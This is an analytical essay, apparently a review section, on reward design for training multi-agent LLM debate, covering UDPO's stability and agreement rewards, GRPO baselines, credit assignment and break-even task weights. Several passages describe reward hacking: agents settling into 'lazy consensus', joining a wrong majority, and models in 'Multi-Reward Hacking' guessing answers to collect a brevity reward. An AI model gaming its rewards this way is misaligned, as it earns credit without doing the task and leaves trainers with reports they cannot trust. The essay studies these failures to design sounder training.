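Even when agents agree on the correct answer, their reasons for it can be false. *The Consistency Illusion* gives an example in which three agents correctly agree that atropine is the first drug to give for a slow heartbeat that causes symptoms. One attributes its effect to stimulating a receptor in the heart, another to blocking a different receptor, and another to inhibiting an enzyme. At most one of these explanations can be true, so at least two agents have made a false claim, but a test that checks only the final choice would give all three full marks.

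To find out how common this is, the paper compared the reasoning steps of agents that chose the same answer, before and after one round of debate, on two medical tests. The share of matched steps that a program flagged as contradictory fell from 10.4% to 3.5% on the first test and from 14.4% to 5.4% on the second. On a scale where 1 is the most similar, the similarity of the reasoning also fell, from 0.801 to 0.787 on the first test and from 0.801 to 0.769 on the second.

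Neither result is strong. The contradiction scores leave out questions on which no two agents agreed, and if those questions counted as fully contradictory, debate would have more contradictions than independent voting. The similarity scores are less vulnerable to this problem, but the combined measure of aligned reasoning correlated at only 0.26 with the ratings of medically trained readers. The experiments support the modest conclusion that agents can settle on one answer without their reasoning becoming more similar.

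Stability is also a limited sign of correctness, most clearly on questions that have no correct answer. In Qian's debates on opinion questions, agents nearly always kept their first choice, and those that reported mild disagreement with a peer's objection changed their choice in at most 3.1% of cases. Most of these debates would have scored very well under the stability reward, which would have been measuring commitment to a political or social opinion.

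### Stubborn agents and early agreement

Tang and colleagues found that their uncertainty scores rose and fell together, but Du and colleagues' 2023 experiment suggests that rewarding stability and rewarding early agreement can favor different behavior. Its stubborn agents debated for longer but reached better answers. The prompt for these agents was only slightly different: it told them to use the others' opinions "as additional advice" instead of asking for an update "based off" those opinions. Du and colleagues found the ChatGPT agents rather agreeable by default and suspected that training on human feedback had made them so.

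The agreement reward penalises such a delay, but the stability reward would not, because it counts flips regardless of when they happen. If the agents need the extra rounds to check an argument before accepting it, the agreement reward discourages the behaviour that Du and colleagues found useful.

Some agents never change their answers. Du and colleagues also saw debates in which every agent began with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one. Those groups needed agents that could abandon their first answers as well as resist agreeing too quickly.

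### Does talking help on average?

Two theories differ on when stable, agreeing agents are right because they make different assumptions about what an agent learns from another agent's message. Choi and colleagues treat each message as a vote. Agent $i$ has a weight $\alpha_i^{(k)}$ on each possible answer $k$, and the weights add up to $S_i$. The agent gives answer $k$ with probability $\alpha_i^{(k)}/S_i$. After reading a round of answers, it adds 1 to an answer's weight for each agent that gave that answer, regardless of their reasons.

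Let $p_i$ be the agent's probability of giving the correct answer, and $\bar{p}$ the average of this probability over the group. If every agent reads all $N$ answers, including its own, the expected value of $p_i$ after one round is

$$\mathbb{E}[p_i'] = \frac{S_i\, p_i + N \bar{p}}{S_i + N}$$

If the agents start out alike, $p_i = \bar{p}$ and the right-hand side equals $p_i$. The expected change is therefore zero, which is the martingale result.

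The same update rule can describe agents that differ. Write $w_i = S_i/(S_i+N)$ for how firmly agent $i$ holds its position, from 0 to 1. Averaging the expected values over the group gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar{p}'] = \bar{p} + \operatorname{Cov}(w_i, p_i)$$

In this model, the group improves on average only if the agents more likely to be right are also firmer. Suppose one agent has $p = 0.9$ and two have $p = 0.3$, for an average of 0.5. If all three are equally firm, the expected average stays at 0.5, however firm they are. If the first agent has a total weight of 9 and the others have 3 each, the expected average rises to 0.533. If the first has 3 and the others have 9 each, it falls to 0.467.

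Agents can also gain by giving more weight to better-informed peers. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that if agents attach confidence scores to their answers, and these scores are positively correlated with correctness, the martingale becomes a submartingale, so belief in the correct answer is expected to rise. The paper also recommends more varied first answers, which don't change the martingale but make it more likely that at least one agent starts with the right answer.

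Debate can make a majority vote less accurate even when it leaves each agent's accuracy unchanged. If five agents are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 68% of the time. If debate then makes all five give the same answer to every question, while each is still right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 60% of the time, because correct agents can no longer outvote mistaken ones.

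Choi and colleagues' measurements fit this account, since average accuracy fell as debates got longer. Averaged over seven tests, five copies of Qwen2.5-7B scored 76.9% by voting without debate, 73.8% after two rounds of debate in which each copy read all the others' responses, and 70.5% after five rounds. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 72.4%, 69.3% and 67.6%. Debate scored higher than voting on some individual tests, and might do so on more with another model or a better prompt.

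The more hopeful theory is by Hu and colleagues, from 2025. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, set it beside Choi and colleagues' model. Hu and colleagues assume that an unobserved concept $\theta$, roughly a way of understanding the question, produces each response. An agent that reads the responses $z_1, \dots, z_n$ to question $x$ judges each concept by how well it explains them all:

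$$P(\theta \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_n) \propto P(\theta)\, P(x \mid \theta) \prod_{j=1}^{n} P(z_j \mid \theta)$$

Here a message that fits one concept much better than the others counts for more than one vote, so a clear proof can outweigh several bare assertions. Hu and colleagues also assume a "correct seed", meaning that at least one first response fits the true concept better than any false one. They prove that expected correctness in the next round is then higher than it would be without such a response. They also prove that, under some further conditions, the debate is more likely to end in the right answer than a vote on the first responses.

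Only the second of these theorems implies that debate beats voting. The first compares a group that has a correct seed with a group that lacks one, so it doesn't show whether a group improves from one round to the next. For example, in Hao and colleagues' experiment with chosen peers, one correct peer among four raised accuracy from 5.6% to 14.0%, as the first theorem would suggest, but 86% of answers were still wrong.

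Hu and colleagues' product also treats the responses as independent evidence once the concept is fixed. If a false concept makes a certain response twice as likely as the true concept does, three independent responses of that kind multiply the odds of the false concept by eight. If the three agents are copies that repeat one mistake, the odds should only double, but an agent that follows the formula still multiplies them by eight. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) also concludes from this kind of model that varied responses can strengthen a correct hypothesis, while correlated responses can entrench a shared misconception.

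Which theory fits a group therefore depends on whether agents weigh reasons or count answers, whether their errors are independent, and whether any agent starts near the truth. Yoa and colleagues regard the theories as compatible and argue for debating only when the second theory is likely to apply. For copies of one model, the independence assumption is doubtful, and Hao and colleagues found that agents often have no correct peer. Choi and colleagues' model probably fits such groups better, although the small gain in individual accuracy that Hao and colleagues found suggests that agents weigh reasons to some extent.

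### From correlation to incentive

Tang and colleagues measured correlations across debates on different questions, and easy questions tend to produce answers that are right, unanimous and stable. Differences in difficulty alone could therefore explain much of the correlations, even if agreeing sooner on a particular question never made an answer more accurate.

Suppose an untrained group answers 100 questions. It gets all 70 easy questions right and agrees early on 65 of them. Of the 30 hard questions, it gets 10 right and agrees early on five, two of them correctly. Early agreement is a strong sign that an answer is correct, since 67 of 70 early agreements are right, compared with 13 of the other 30 answers. Now suppose training makes the group agree early on every question without changing any final answer. Accuracy is still 80% and the agreement reward is at its maximum, but early agreement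 no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. Someone who relied on the old relationship would expect about 96% of the answers to be right.

An experiment on untrained agents hints at what pressure towards stability does by itself. Hao and colleagues tried to stop agents from adopting a peer's answer when they seemed likely to do so, without using the correct answers to decide which agents to stop. The agents adopted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, and accuracy did not detectably improve. Du and colleagues' stubborn prompt, also used without training, did better. Together, the two results suggest that the effect of firmness depends on the agents and on what else they are told to do.

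During training, the group can raise its stability and agreement rewards in more than one way. The agents can learn to find the right answer in the first round, which would make their debates both more stable and more accurate. They can also learn to voice fewer doubts and join the majority sooner, which requires no new problem-solving ability and which untrained agents already do to some extent. Neither reward favours the first change over the second.

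In terms of the covariance above, training needs to make agents firmer when they are right than when they are wrong. Tang and colleagues' three uncertainty-based rewards do not depend on whether an agent is right, so only the task reward can produce that difference.

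## How the combined reward is optimised

The task reward, $r_{\text{task}}$, is 1 if the majority answer in the last round matches the known correct answer and 0 otherwise. Tang and colleagues combine it with the stability, agreement and final-decision rewards in a training method called Uncertainty-Driven Policy Optimization (UDPO). Agent $i$ receives a weighted sum for each debate record:

$$r^{(i)}(\tau) = \alpha^{(i)} r_{\text{intra}} + \beta^{(i)} r_{\text{inter}} + \gamma^{(i)} r_{\text{sys}} + \lambda^{(i)} r_{\text{task}}$$

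### Weights for steady and unsteady agents

Before training, the agents debate questions from a held-out tenth of the training data. Tang and colleagues record how much each agent changes its answers ($\bar{U}_{\text{intra}}^{(i)}$), how much it adds to the disagreement ($\bar{U}_{\text{inter}}^{(i)}$), and how often the group's decision would change without its vote ($\bar{L}^{(i)}$). They then set

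$$\alpha^{(i)} = \alpha_{\text{base}}\big(1 + \kappa \bar{U}_{\text{intra}}^{(i)}\big), \qquad \beta^{(i)} = \beta_{\text{base}}\big(1 + \kappa \bar{U}_{\text{inter}}^{(i)}\big)$$

$$\gamma^{(i)} = \gamma_{\text{base}}\big(1 + \kappa \bar{L}^{(i)}\big), \qquad \lambda^{(i)} = \frac{\lambda_{\text{base}}}{1 + \kappa \bar{U}_{\text{sys}}^{(i)}}$$

with $\kappa = 1.5$. Suppose an unsteady agent scores 0.4 on every measure and a steady one scores 0.1. The unsteady agent's stability, agreement and final-decision weights are 1.6 times their base values, and its task weight is 0.625 times its base value. For the steady agent, the factors are 1.15 and 0.87. At the extreme, an agent that scores 1 on everything has factors of 2.5 and 0.4.

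Tang and colleagues give two reasons for this. Training an already stable agent to be more stable could harm its task performance, and training is more efficient if it concentrates on the agents that contribute most to failed debates. But the warm-up doesn't record whether an agent was right, so an agent that often disagrees because it alone has the correct answer gets the same larger agreement weight as one that often disagrees because it is mistaken.

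The paper also leaves parts of the method unspecified. It sets $\lambda_{\text{base}}$ to 1 but gives no values for the other three base weights, and says only that they depend on Cohen's d, a standardised measure of the difference between two averages. It doesn't define $\bar{U}_{\text{sys}}^{(i)}$ for a single agent either. If every agent gets the group's average, all their task weights are the same.

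### From a debate to an update

At each training step, the agents debate a batch of questions, and the trainer scores the records of the debates. The main experiments used 32 records per batch. The trainer subtracts the batch's average reward, $b$, from each record's reward to get the advantage, $\hat{A}^{(i)}(\tau) = r^{(i)}(\tau) - b$. Records with a positive advantage become more probable.

To stop one batch from changing an agent too much, UDPO compares the agent with a reference model, usually an earlier copy of itself. Let $\rho$ be the probability of the record under the current agent divided by its probability under the reference. The update increases

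$$\min\big(\rho \hat{A},\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}\big) - \eta^{(i)}\, \mathrm{KL}$$

averaged over the records. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, a record with a positive advantage has no further effect through the first term once it is 1.2 times as probable as under the reference. A record with a negative advantage stops mattering once it is 0.8 times as probable. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the agent's response probabilities have moved from the reference's. Its weight $\eta^{(i)}$ runs from 0.01 for the steadiest agents to 0.025 for the least steady, so the penalty holds unsteady agents closer to the reference.

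Because $\rho$ covers a whole record, small changes in token probabilities can bring it to the limit. If $\rho$ includes the full text of an agent's six responses, at 200 tokens each, raising every token's probability by 0.015% is enough. *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost* (Qiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of GRPO that applies the limit to each token separately. UDPO's algorithm also periodically replaces the reference with the current agent, so the KL penalty limits how fast an agent drifts but not how far it drifts over the ten epochs of training.

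The printed algorithm uses one set of parameters and one set of weights, whereas in the text each agent has its own. It also omits the warm-up and the replay of selected debates, and it samples debates from the current agents, although the formula above assumes that they come from the reference. The text is probably the better guide on parameters, because the main experiments combined different models, such as Llama-4-Scout and Phi-4, which cannot share one set. Tang and colleagues' ablation experiments remove one reward at a time, but none uses equal weights for all agents or leaves out replay, so it is unclear how much agent-specific weights or replay contribute.

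### Which debates training repeats

Replay means training again on stored examples. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015) proposed replaying the important ones more often in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, and their measure of importance was how far an agent's prediction of its reward had been off. UDPO measures importance by uncertainty instead:

$$U(\tau) = \alpha(1 - r_{\text{intra}}) + \beta(1 - r_{\text{inter}}) + \gamma(1 - r_{\text{sys}})$$

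By default, the chance of replaying a debate is proportional to $U(\tau)$. Tang and colleagues reason that uncertain debates come from difficult questions, which deserve more training.

This formula omits the task reward. With equal weights, debate 2 in the earlier table, where the correct agent persuades the others, has $U = 0.667$. Debate 3, where the correct agent gives in, has $U = 0.333$. Debates 1 and 4, where the agents are unanimous throughout, both have $U = 0$. If the store held only these four debates, training would draw debate 2 two thirds of the time and debate 3 one third of the time. It would never replay debate 1, where every agent is wrong in every round.

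The question behind debate 1 still comes up in ordinary passes through the training data, but it gets no extra training. This omission could be large, because nearly half of the majority vote's errors in Hao and colleagues' experiment came from groups that were unanimous from the start. Tang and colleagues occasionally re-run stored questions with the updated agents, but this helps only if the agents have begun to disagree. They also give rarely drawn debates more weight to correct for uneven sampling, but this cannot help when a debate has no chance of being drawn.

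*An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay* (2020) addresses a similar problem in ordinary reinforcement learning by setting a minimum priority. In UDPO, this minimum would bring back debates 1 and 4 equally often. Adding $\lambda(1 - r_{\text{task}})$ to $U(\tau)$ would bring back only debate 1, and the trainer already has the correct answers needed to compute this term.

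### One score for thirty responses

With five agents and five rounds, each flip lowers every agent's stability reward by 1/20, regardless of which agent flipped or whether the new answer was right. Credit assignment means working out how much each action contributed to a shared result.

Agent-specific weights don't solve this problem, because they multiply a score shared by the whole group. In the earlier example with a base weight of 1, if the steady agent changes its answer, it loses 0.058, while the unsteady agent, which kept its answer, loses 0.08.

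Each agent's advantage also applies to all six of its responses. If debate 2 has a positive advantage, training reinforces the two mistaken first answers along with the argument that corrected them. Over many debates, mistaken answers should appear more often in records with low rewards, so some of this error averages out. However, the agents need more debates to learn than they would if each response were credited separately.

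In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) measure a message's contribution directly with a method called C3. It returns to a point in the exchange, substitutes several alternative messages, and lets the remaining agents finish the exchange after each one. A message's credit is the average final reward that follows it minus the average that follows the alternatives. In a two-agent team, C3's rankings of messages correlated at 0.69 with rankings from many more reruns, compared with 0.29 for a model trained to predict the credit. Training with C3 beat another method, MAGRPO, by 8.28 percentage points on a mathematics test.

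In a debate with a task reward, this procedure could distinguish a flip that led the group to the right answer from one that led it away. But it requires a lot of computation. C3 needs at least two alternatives at every decision point, so a debate with 30 responses would need at least 60 partial reruns. Chen and colleagues tested it on exchanges with at most ten decision points. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) considers straightforward reruns too computationally demanding for long responses and proposes estimates that need less computation, many of which reuse responses the trainer has already sampled.

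### What a debate is compared with

UDPO's baseline comes from debates on different questions, so an advantage partly reflects how hard the question was. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, instead uses the average of several attempts at the same question. For attempt $j$ with reward $R_j$,

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. In an example from *What Broke & Why* (2026), four attempts earn 1, 0, 0 and 1. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is also 0.5, so the two right answers get an advantage of 1 and the two wrong ones −1.

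The choice of baseline can reverse the sign of an advantage. With all four weights set to 1, debate 2 has a reward of 3.33. Suppose the only other debate in its batch is debate 4, on an easier question that every agent answers correctly from the start. Debate 4 has a reward of 4, so the average is 3.67 and debate 2's advantage is −0.33. The update therefore makes a successful correction less likely. If the baseline is instead the average of debates 2 and 3, two attempts at the same question, debate 3's reward of 2.67 brings the average to 3, and debate 2's advantage is +0.33 before the division.

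This doesn't mean that UDPO trains agents in the wrong direction on average. In a batch with debate 4, debate 3 would get an even lower advantage than debate 2, so training would still favour debate 2 over debate 3. *Le Critique* (2026) explains that a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged if it carries no extra information about the action being scored. A batch average does include the debate's own reward, but with 32 debates this only makes the advantage 1/32 smaller. The main drawback is noise, because differences between questions cancel only when the compared attempts share a question, as Chen and colleagues point out.

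The agents' different weights add to the noise if they share one baseline, and Tang and colleagues' formula writes the baseline $b$ without an agent index. With base weights of 1, a stable, unanimous and correct debate earns the unsteady agent a reward of 5.43 and the steady agent 4.32. Relative to the average of the two, the advantage is +0.55 for the unsteady agent and −0.55 for the steady one. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes a remedy, which is to normalise each agent's advantages using only that agent's rewards.

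GRPO can exaggerate small differences in the combined reward. When correctness is the only reward and all the attempts at a question are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero, and *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) notes that the model learns nothing from them. Under the combined reward, attempts that are all wrong can still differ in stability and agreement. If two wrong debates differ by a single flip, dividing by the standard deviation gives them advantages of +1 and −1, the same as for a right and a wrong answer in the earlier example. Training would then push the agents to stick to their wrong answer as strongly as it would push them towards a right one. Even with rewards for correctness alone, the division favours very easy and very hard questions. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates that improvement on a question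 solved 5% or 95% of the time gets more than twice the weight of improvement on one solved half the time. A designer can avoid both effects by subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

### Rewarding each round

Qiao and colleagues avoid much of the credit problem by scoring every response separately. In their method, Uncertainty-Guided Multi-Agent Debate (UMAD), a response earns 1 if its answer is correct and 0 otherwise, in every round. It also earns a bonus if the other agents improve in the next round:

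$$r_{i,t}^{\text{eu}} = \frac{0.25}{N-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \Delta R_{\text{peer}}(j, t+1)$$

Here $\Delta R_{\text{peer}}$ is the average change in agent $j$'s correctness after it reads agent $i$'s response. The trainer runs five debates on each question and calculates the advantages as in GRPO.

The correctness reward alone now ranks the debates differently from the stability and agreement rewards. Across all agents and rounds, debate 2 contains nine correct responses and debate 3 only one. A debate in which the correct agent keeps its answer to the end but persuades no one contains four, so it scores higher than one in which that agent gives in.

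The bonus is less precise with more than two agents. In debate 2, one mistaken agent corrects itself in round 1, so the agent that was right in round 0 gets a bonus of 0.125. The other mistaken agent gets the same bonus, although it had argued for the wrong answer. Qiao and colleagues trained pairs, where each agent has only one peer, so this problem did not arise.

UMAD also treats uncertainty differently from UDPO, whose stability reward is the same for confident right and confident wrong answers. UMAD measures an agent's uncertainty from the probabilities it assigned to its own words. It then multiplies the advantage by about 0.78 for a response one standard deviation less certain than its group's average, and by about 1.28 for one that is one standard deviation more certain. Confidence therefore increases both the gain from a right answer and the loss from a wrong one.

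Qiao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B and the stronger Qwen3-4B on two-round debates about mathematics, then tested them over five rounds. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 54.8% on five tests without training, 60.2% after multi-agent training without the bonus or the certainty weighting, and 66.5% with both. Training each model alone before they debated also brought Qwen2.5-3B to 60.2%, but it brought Qwen3-4B to 67.8%, compared with 65.8% under UMAD. Pairs made up of two copies of the same model gained little.

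These figures need some caution because two of the five tests have only 30 questions each, and the reported margins come from repeating the evaluation, not the training. The weaker model scored 53.5% with the bonus alone and 55.9% with the certainty weighting alone, both below the 60.2% it scored when trained with neither, so it is hard to say why the combination worked.

Agents trained without the two additions sometimes settled into what Qiao and colleagues call lazy consensus, giving responses such as "I agree with the other agent's answer." If the other agent is right, the agent that agrees earns the full reward for correctness without doing any reasoning of its own.

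## How much weight a reward for correctness needs

Tang and colleagues write that task supervision ensures that training reinforces stability only when it accompanies correctness, but their formula does not guarantee this. It adds the task reward to the other three rewards, so a debate that ends on a wrong answer loses the task reward but keeps its rewards for stability and agreement. The weights therefore determine whether a group gains more from being right or from being steady. Their ablations remove each of the other rewards in turn but never the task reward, so they do not show how much weight it needs.

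### Break-even weights

The four example debates show how much weight the task reward needs relative to the other rewards. For simplicity, the weights here are the same for every agent: $\alpha$ for stability, $\beta$ for agreement, $\gamma$ for the final decision and $\lambda$ for the task.

| Debate | Total reward | With all weights at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1: wrong throughout | $\alpha + \beta + \gamma$ | 3.00 |
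| 2: the correct agent persuades | $\tfrac{2}{3}(\alpha+\beta) + \gamma + \lambda$ | 3.33 |
| 3: the correct agent gives in | $\tfrac{5}{6}(\alpha+\beta) + \gamma$ | 2.67 |
| 4: correct throughout | $\alpha + \beta + \gamma + \lambda$ | 4.00 |

All four debates end unanimously, so $\gamma$ drops out of every comparison. Debate 2 earns more than debate 3 only if

$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha+\beta}{6}$$

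and more than debate 1 only if

$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha+\beta}{3}$$

Debate 4 earns the most with any positive weights, so the conflict arises only when the agents do not all start out right.

The first condition determines whether a lone correct agent does better by persuading the others than by giving in. The second determines whether it should state its answer at all. If $\lambda$ is too small, the group earns more when that agent opens with the same wrong answer as the others than when it opens with the right answer and persuades them all.

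Both conditions assume that persuasion works. Suppose instead that it works with probability $p$, and that otherwise the agent gives in as in debate 3. Opening with the right answer then pays only if

$$\lambda > \frac{1+p}{6p}\,(\alpha+\beta)$$

If $p$ is 0.2, $\lambda$ has to exceed $\alpha+\beta$, which is three times the threshold when persuasion always works. A $p$ that low is realistic for untrained models, which usually settle on the initial majority's answer.

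Tang and colleagues do not report their base weights for stability and agreement, so readers cannot check their actual weights against these conditions. For illustration only, if every base weight were 1, their weight rule would give $\alpha = 1.342$, $\beta = 1.258$ and $\lambda = 0.70$ at the average uncertainties of their untrained five-agent group on GSM8K. Those averages were 0.228 for changes of answer, 0.172 for disagreement and 0.285 for the final vote. This $\lambda$ meets the first condition, which requires 0.43, but not the second, which requires 0.87. The averages for their three-agent group lead to the same result, with $\lambda = 0.64$ against thresholds of 0.46 and 0.92. Under this rule, the conditions become harder to meet as the agents become more uncertain.

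If each of the three unreported base weights were instead a third, the second condition would require a $\lambda$ of only 0.29. The required $\lambda$ also depends on how the debate unfolds. Suppose that, in a debate with five agents and five rounds, one correct agent persuades one more agent in each round. With the illustrative weights, this debate earns more than an immediate wrong consensus if $\lambda$ exceeds 0.69, so 0.70 is just enough. If the group spends one extra round split three to two, the threshold rises to 0.81.

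### How a wrong consensus can gain anyway

Weights that satisfy both conditions can still reinforce a wrong consensus in a particular update. In a batch with one copy each of debates 1 and 2 and two copies of debate 3, with all weights at 1, the average reward is 2.92. Debate 1 earns 3.00, an advantage of +0.08, so the update makes it more likely even though every agent in it is wrong throughout. Its advantage is positive because the two copies of debate 3, in which the correct agent gave in, lower the average.

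Debate 2 has an advantage of +0.42, so the update favours it more. If all four debates are about the same question and the group continues to find the right answer occasionally, debates like the third should become rarer, the average should rise, and debate 1 should eventually fall below it. For debate 1 to fall below the average immediately, $\lambda$ would have to exceed 1.33. The task reward needs more weight when correct debates are rarer. In a batch of ten with one copy each of debates 1 and 2 and eight copies of debate 3, $\lambda$ would have to exceed 3.33.

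No weight is large enough on a question that the group never answers correctly, because the task reward is 0 in every debate. Debate 1 therefore receives $(\alpha+\beta)/6$ more reward than debate 3 whatever $\lambda$ is.

A correct attempt can also get a negative advantage, even without an easier question in the batch. *GDEPO* (2026), which proposes a variant of GRPO, proves that this can happen when other rewards are added to the reward for correctness. For example, if $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the other weights are 1, a batch with one copy of debate 2 and two of debate 1 gives the correct debate an advantage of −0.11.

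### Raising the task weight

A designer could make $\lambda$ large. With three rounds, any debate with a correct final vote earns more than any debate with a wrong one if $\lambda > 1.5\alpha + \beta + \gamma$, because the stability reward can vary by 1.5 and the other two by at most 1. Stability and agreement then have little influence on questions that the group sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, but they are still the only rewards that affect training on questions it always gets wrong.

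Experiments outside debate suggest that weights alone may not be enough. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained single models on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for a response under 200 tokens. With equal weights, the models learned to guess. When asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, the smaller model answered 1 instead of 4 and gave no working.

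Li and colleagues measured the share of new problems on which at least one of four attempts was correct. Qwen3-1.7B scored 48.1% after training on correctness alone and 13.8% after training with equal weights on correctness and brevity. Qwen3-4B scored 63.4% and 22.0%. Giving correctness nine times the weight of brevity hardly helped, with scores of 20.2% for Qwen3-1.7B and 21.3% for Qwen3-4B.

They also tried a deliberately flawed second reward, given for any negative final answer, although only about 5% of the problems had one. The nine-to-one weighting prevented a collapse in the larger model, which scored 61.6%, but the smaller model's score fell to 4.0%. Lowering the flawed reward's weight delayed the smaller model's collapse, but at every weight they tried, almost 100% of its answers ended up negative.

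Their theory explains part of this. In a simple version, a response can either take the easy reward with certainty or attempt the task, which succeeds with probability $\rho$. Attempting the task has the higher expected reward only if the task weight is more than $1/\rho$ times the weight of the easy reward. If the model solves a problem one time in twenty, the task weight must be more than twenty times the easy reward's weight, so no single ratio suits both easy and hard problems.

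GRPO makes this worse because it divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the weight when every attempt at a problem is wrong. A tiny reward for brevity then has as much effect as a large one on the problems where the model most needs to keep trying. UDPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so its weights keep their effect. With equal weights, however, Li and colleagues' models collapsed both with and without the division.

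In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of the same problem. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics with rewards for correctness and for staying under 4,000 tokens. Cutting the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often responses ran over the limit on AIME, a hard competition test. That rate clearly rose only when the weight was cut to 0.25.

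### Paying for stability only when the answer is correct

A different remedy changes the form of the reward. The group receives the other three rewards only if its final answer is right:

$$r = r_{\text{task}}\,\big(\lambda + \alpha r_{\text{intra}} + \beta r_{\text{inter}} + \gamma r_{\text{sys}}\big)$$

With all weights at 1, debates 1 and 3 now earn nothing, debate 2 earns 3.33 and debate 4 earns 4. In the batch of four, the average falls to 0.83 and only debate 2 has a positive advantage. This is much closer to what Tang and colleagues say their task supervision does. (The stability reward should divide the number of flips by $NT$ in this formula, because otherwise it can be negative and a correct debate could earn less than a wrong one.)

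A group that is unsure of the answer can agree at once, or it can deliberate for as long as the agents in debate 2 and raise its chance of being right. If the rewards are summed with all weights at 1, deliberating earns a higher expected reward only if it raises that chance by more than 67 percentage points. With the illustrative weights above, the required increase is 124 points, which is impossible. If the other rewards instead depend on a correct answer, the chance has to rise by more than a fifth of its initial value, for example from 60% to above 72%.

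*What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of training language models, recommends the same change. In a run with summed rewards, the total was still rising at step 1,302 while accuracy was falling, and the author concluded that changing the weights would only move the problem elsewhere. *ReCode* (2025) uses a conditional reward for programming, in which a second model scores the quality of the reasoning, but the score counts only if the program passes its tests. A conditional reward also gives training something to learn from when every attempt is correct. Debates 2 and 4, for example, would still receive different rewards under a conditional stability reward.

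The best evidence comes from Li and colleagues. Their version, Trust-Anchored Gating, briefly trains a copy of the model on each reward alone before the main training, then gives priority to the reward that changes the model least. In their experiments, that was always correctness. A debate designer who has the correct answers can give priority to correctness without this test. With brevity as the second reward, the two models' responses were 33% and 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone, but their accuracy was 3 to 5 points lower, at 45.3% and 58.1%. With the reward for negative answers, the models did as well or nearly as well as after training on correctness alone.

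It matters that a correct answer still earns something without the second reward. Li and colleagues also tried rewarding only responses that met both criteria, and when the second criterion was brevity, this did as badly as simply adding the two rewards. Under this scheme a long correct solution earns nothing, while a short guess earns the reward whenever it happens to be right.

Liu and colleagues had more mixed results. When they rewarded length only if the answer was correct, GRPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, but accuracy fell by about one point on three of the other four tests. The share of AIME responses over the length limit rose from 2.1% to 29.2%. In debate, the equivalent would be a group that is right slightly more often but takes longer and changes its answers more.

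None of these experiments involved debate, where the condition has a further limitation. It depends on the group's final vote, so a lone correct agent that persuades no one gets no reward, whether it holds out or gives in. But the agent no longer gains by giving in, and holding out is worthwhile if there is any chance of persuading the others.

### Comparing debates on the same question

Comparing only debates on the same question would remove the noise from differences in difficulty, but it would not change which debate earns more. If the four debates in the batch above were all about one question, the average would still be 2.92 and the wrong consensus would still gain. Li and colleagues' models also collapsed, even though GRPO compared attempts at the same problem. Comparing debates this way also takes a lot of computation, since eight debates among five agents, with an opening answer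 and five rounds of revision, require 240 responses per question.

Liu and colleagues standardise each reward separately within a question before adding them up. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B scored 29.4% on AIME with this method, compared with 23.1% when the sum was standardised instead. It had scored 29.8% before any training, so the method mostly prevented a drop in accuracy. When Li and colleagues tested a closely related method, it collapsed, as the plain sum did.

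The length limits probably explain much of this disagreement, because many models can solve a hard problem in 4,000 tokens but few can in 200. When debating agents start out right, they can earn both rewards without sacrificing either, so stability is closer to that seen under the generous limit. When most of them start out wrong, it is closer to that seen under the strict limit. The collapses therefore suggest a risk on hard questions more than a likely outcome of debate training in general, and Tang and colleagues report that accuracy rose under their summed reward.

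### Changing the weights during training

A designer could also start with a high stability weight and lower it later, so that correctness dominates by the end of training. Li and colleagues and Liu and colleagues kept each weight fixed within a run, so their sweeps do not test this directly, but their training curves suggest a risk. In Liu and colleagues' runs, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B reached almost the full length reward within about 100 of 500 steps, and correctness dropped at the same time. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that still occurs, so if a group has stopped giving minority answers by the time the stability weight falls, there may be few successful corrections left to reward. Starting with the task reward and adding stability later would avoid this, but early in training the agents would have no pressure to settle.

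UDPO sets its weights once, before training. Recalculating them as the agents become steadier would shift weight towards the task. With base weights of 1 and the uncertainties that Tang and colleagues measured after training, $\lambda$ would be 0.92 and the second condition would require only 0.72. But the weights would shift the same way if the agents had become steady on wrong answers.

### Wrong and missing labels

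All of these remedies rely on the known answers, or labels, and errors in the labels weaken the task reward without weakening the others. Suppose the checker gives the wrong verdict at random on a share $e$ of debates, and that only a share $c$ of the questions have labels at all. If the agents behave the same way on questions with and without labels, the second condition becomes

$$\lambda\, c\,(1-2e) > \frac{\alpha+\beta}{3}$$

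With all weights at 1 and every question labelled, the correctness reward fails once the checker is wrong about more than one debate in six. With the same weights and a perfect checker, it fails once fewer than two thirds of the questions have labels. If half the questions have labels, persuading still earns more than giving in, but agreeing immediately on a wrong answer earns more than either.

Conditional rewards tolerate random errors much better than summed rewards do. With the same weights, the corrected debate keeps its lead over the immediate wrong consensus until the checker errs about 45% of the time. But conditional rewards are more vulnerable to consistent errors. If the answer key contains the wrong answer W, the summed reward gives debate 1 a total of 4.00 and debate 2 a total of 2.33, while the conditional reward gives them 4.00 and 0.

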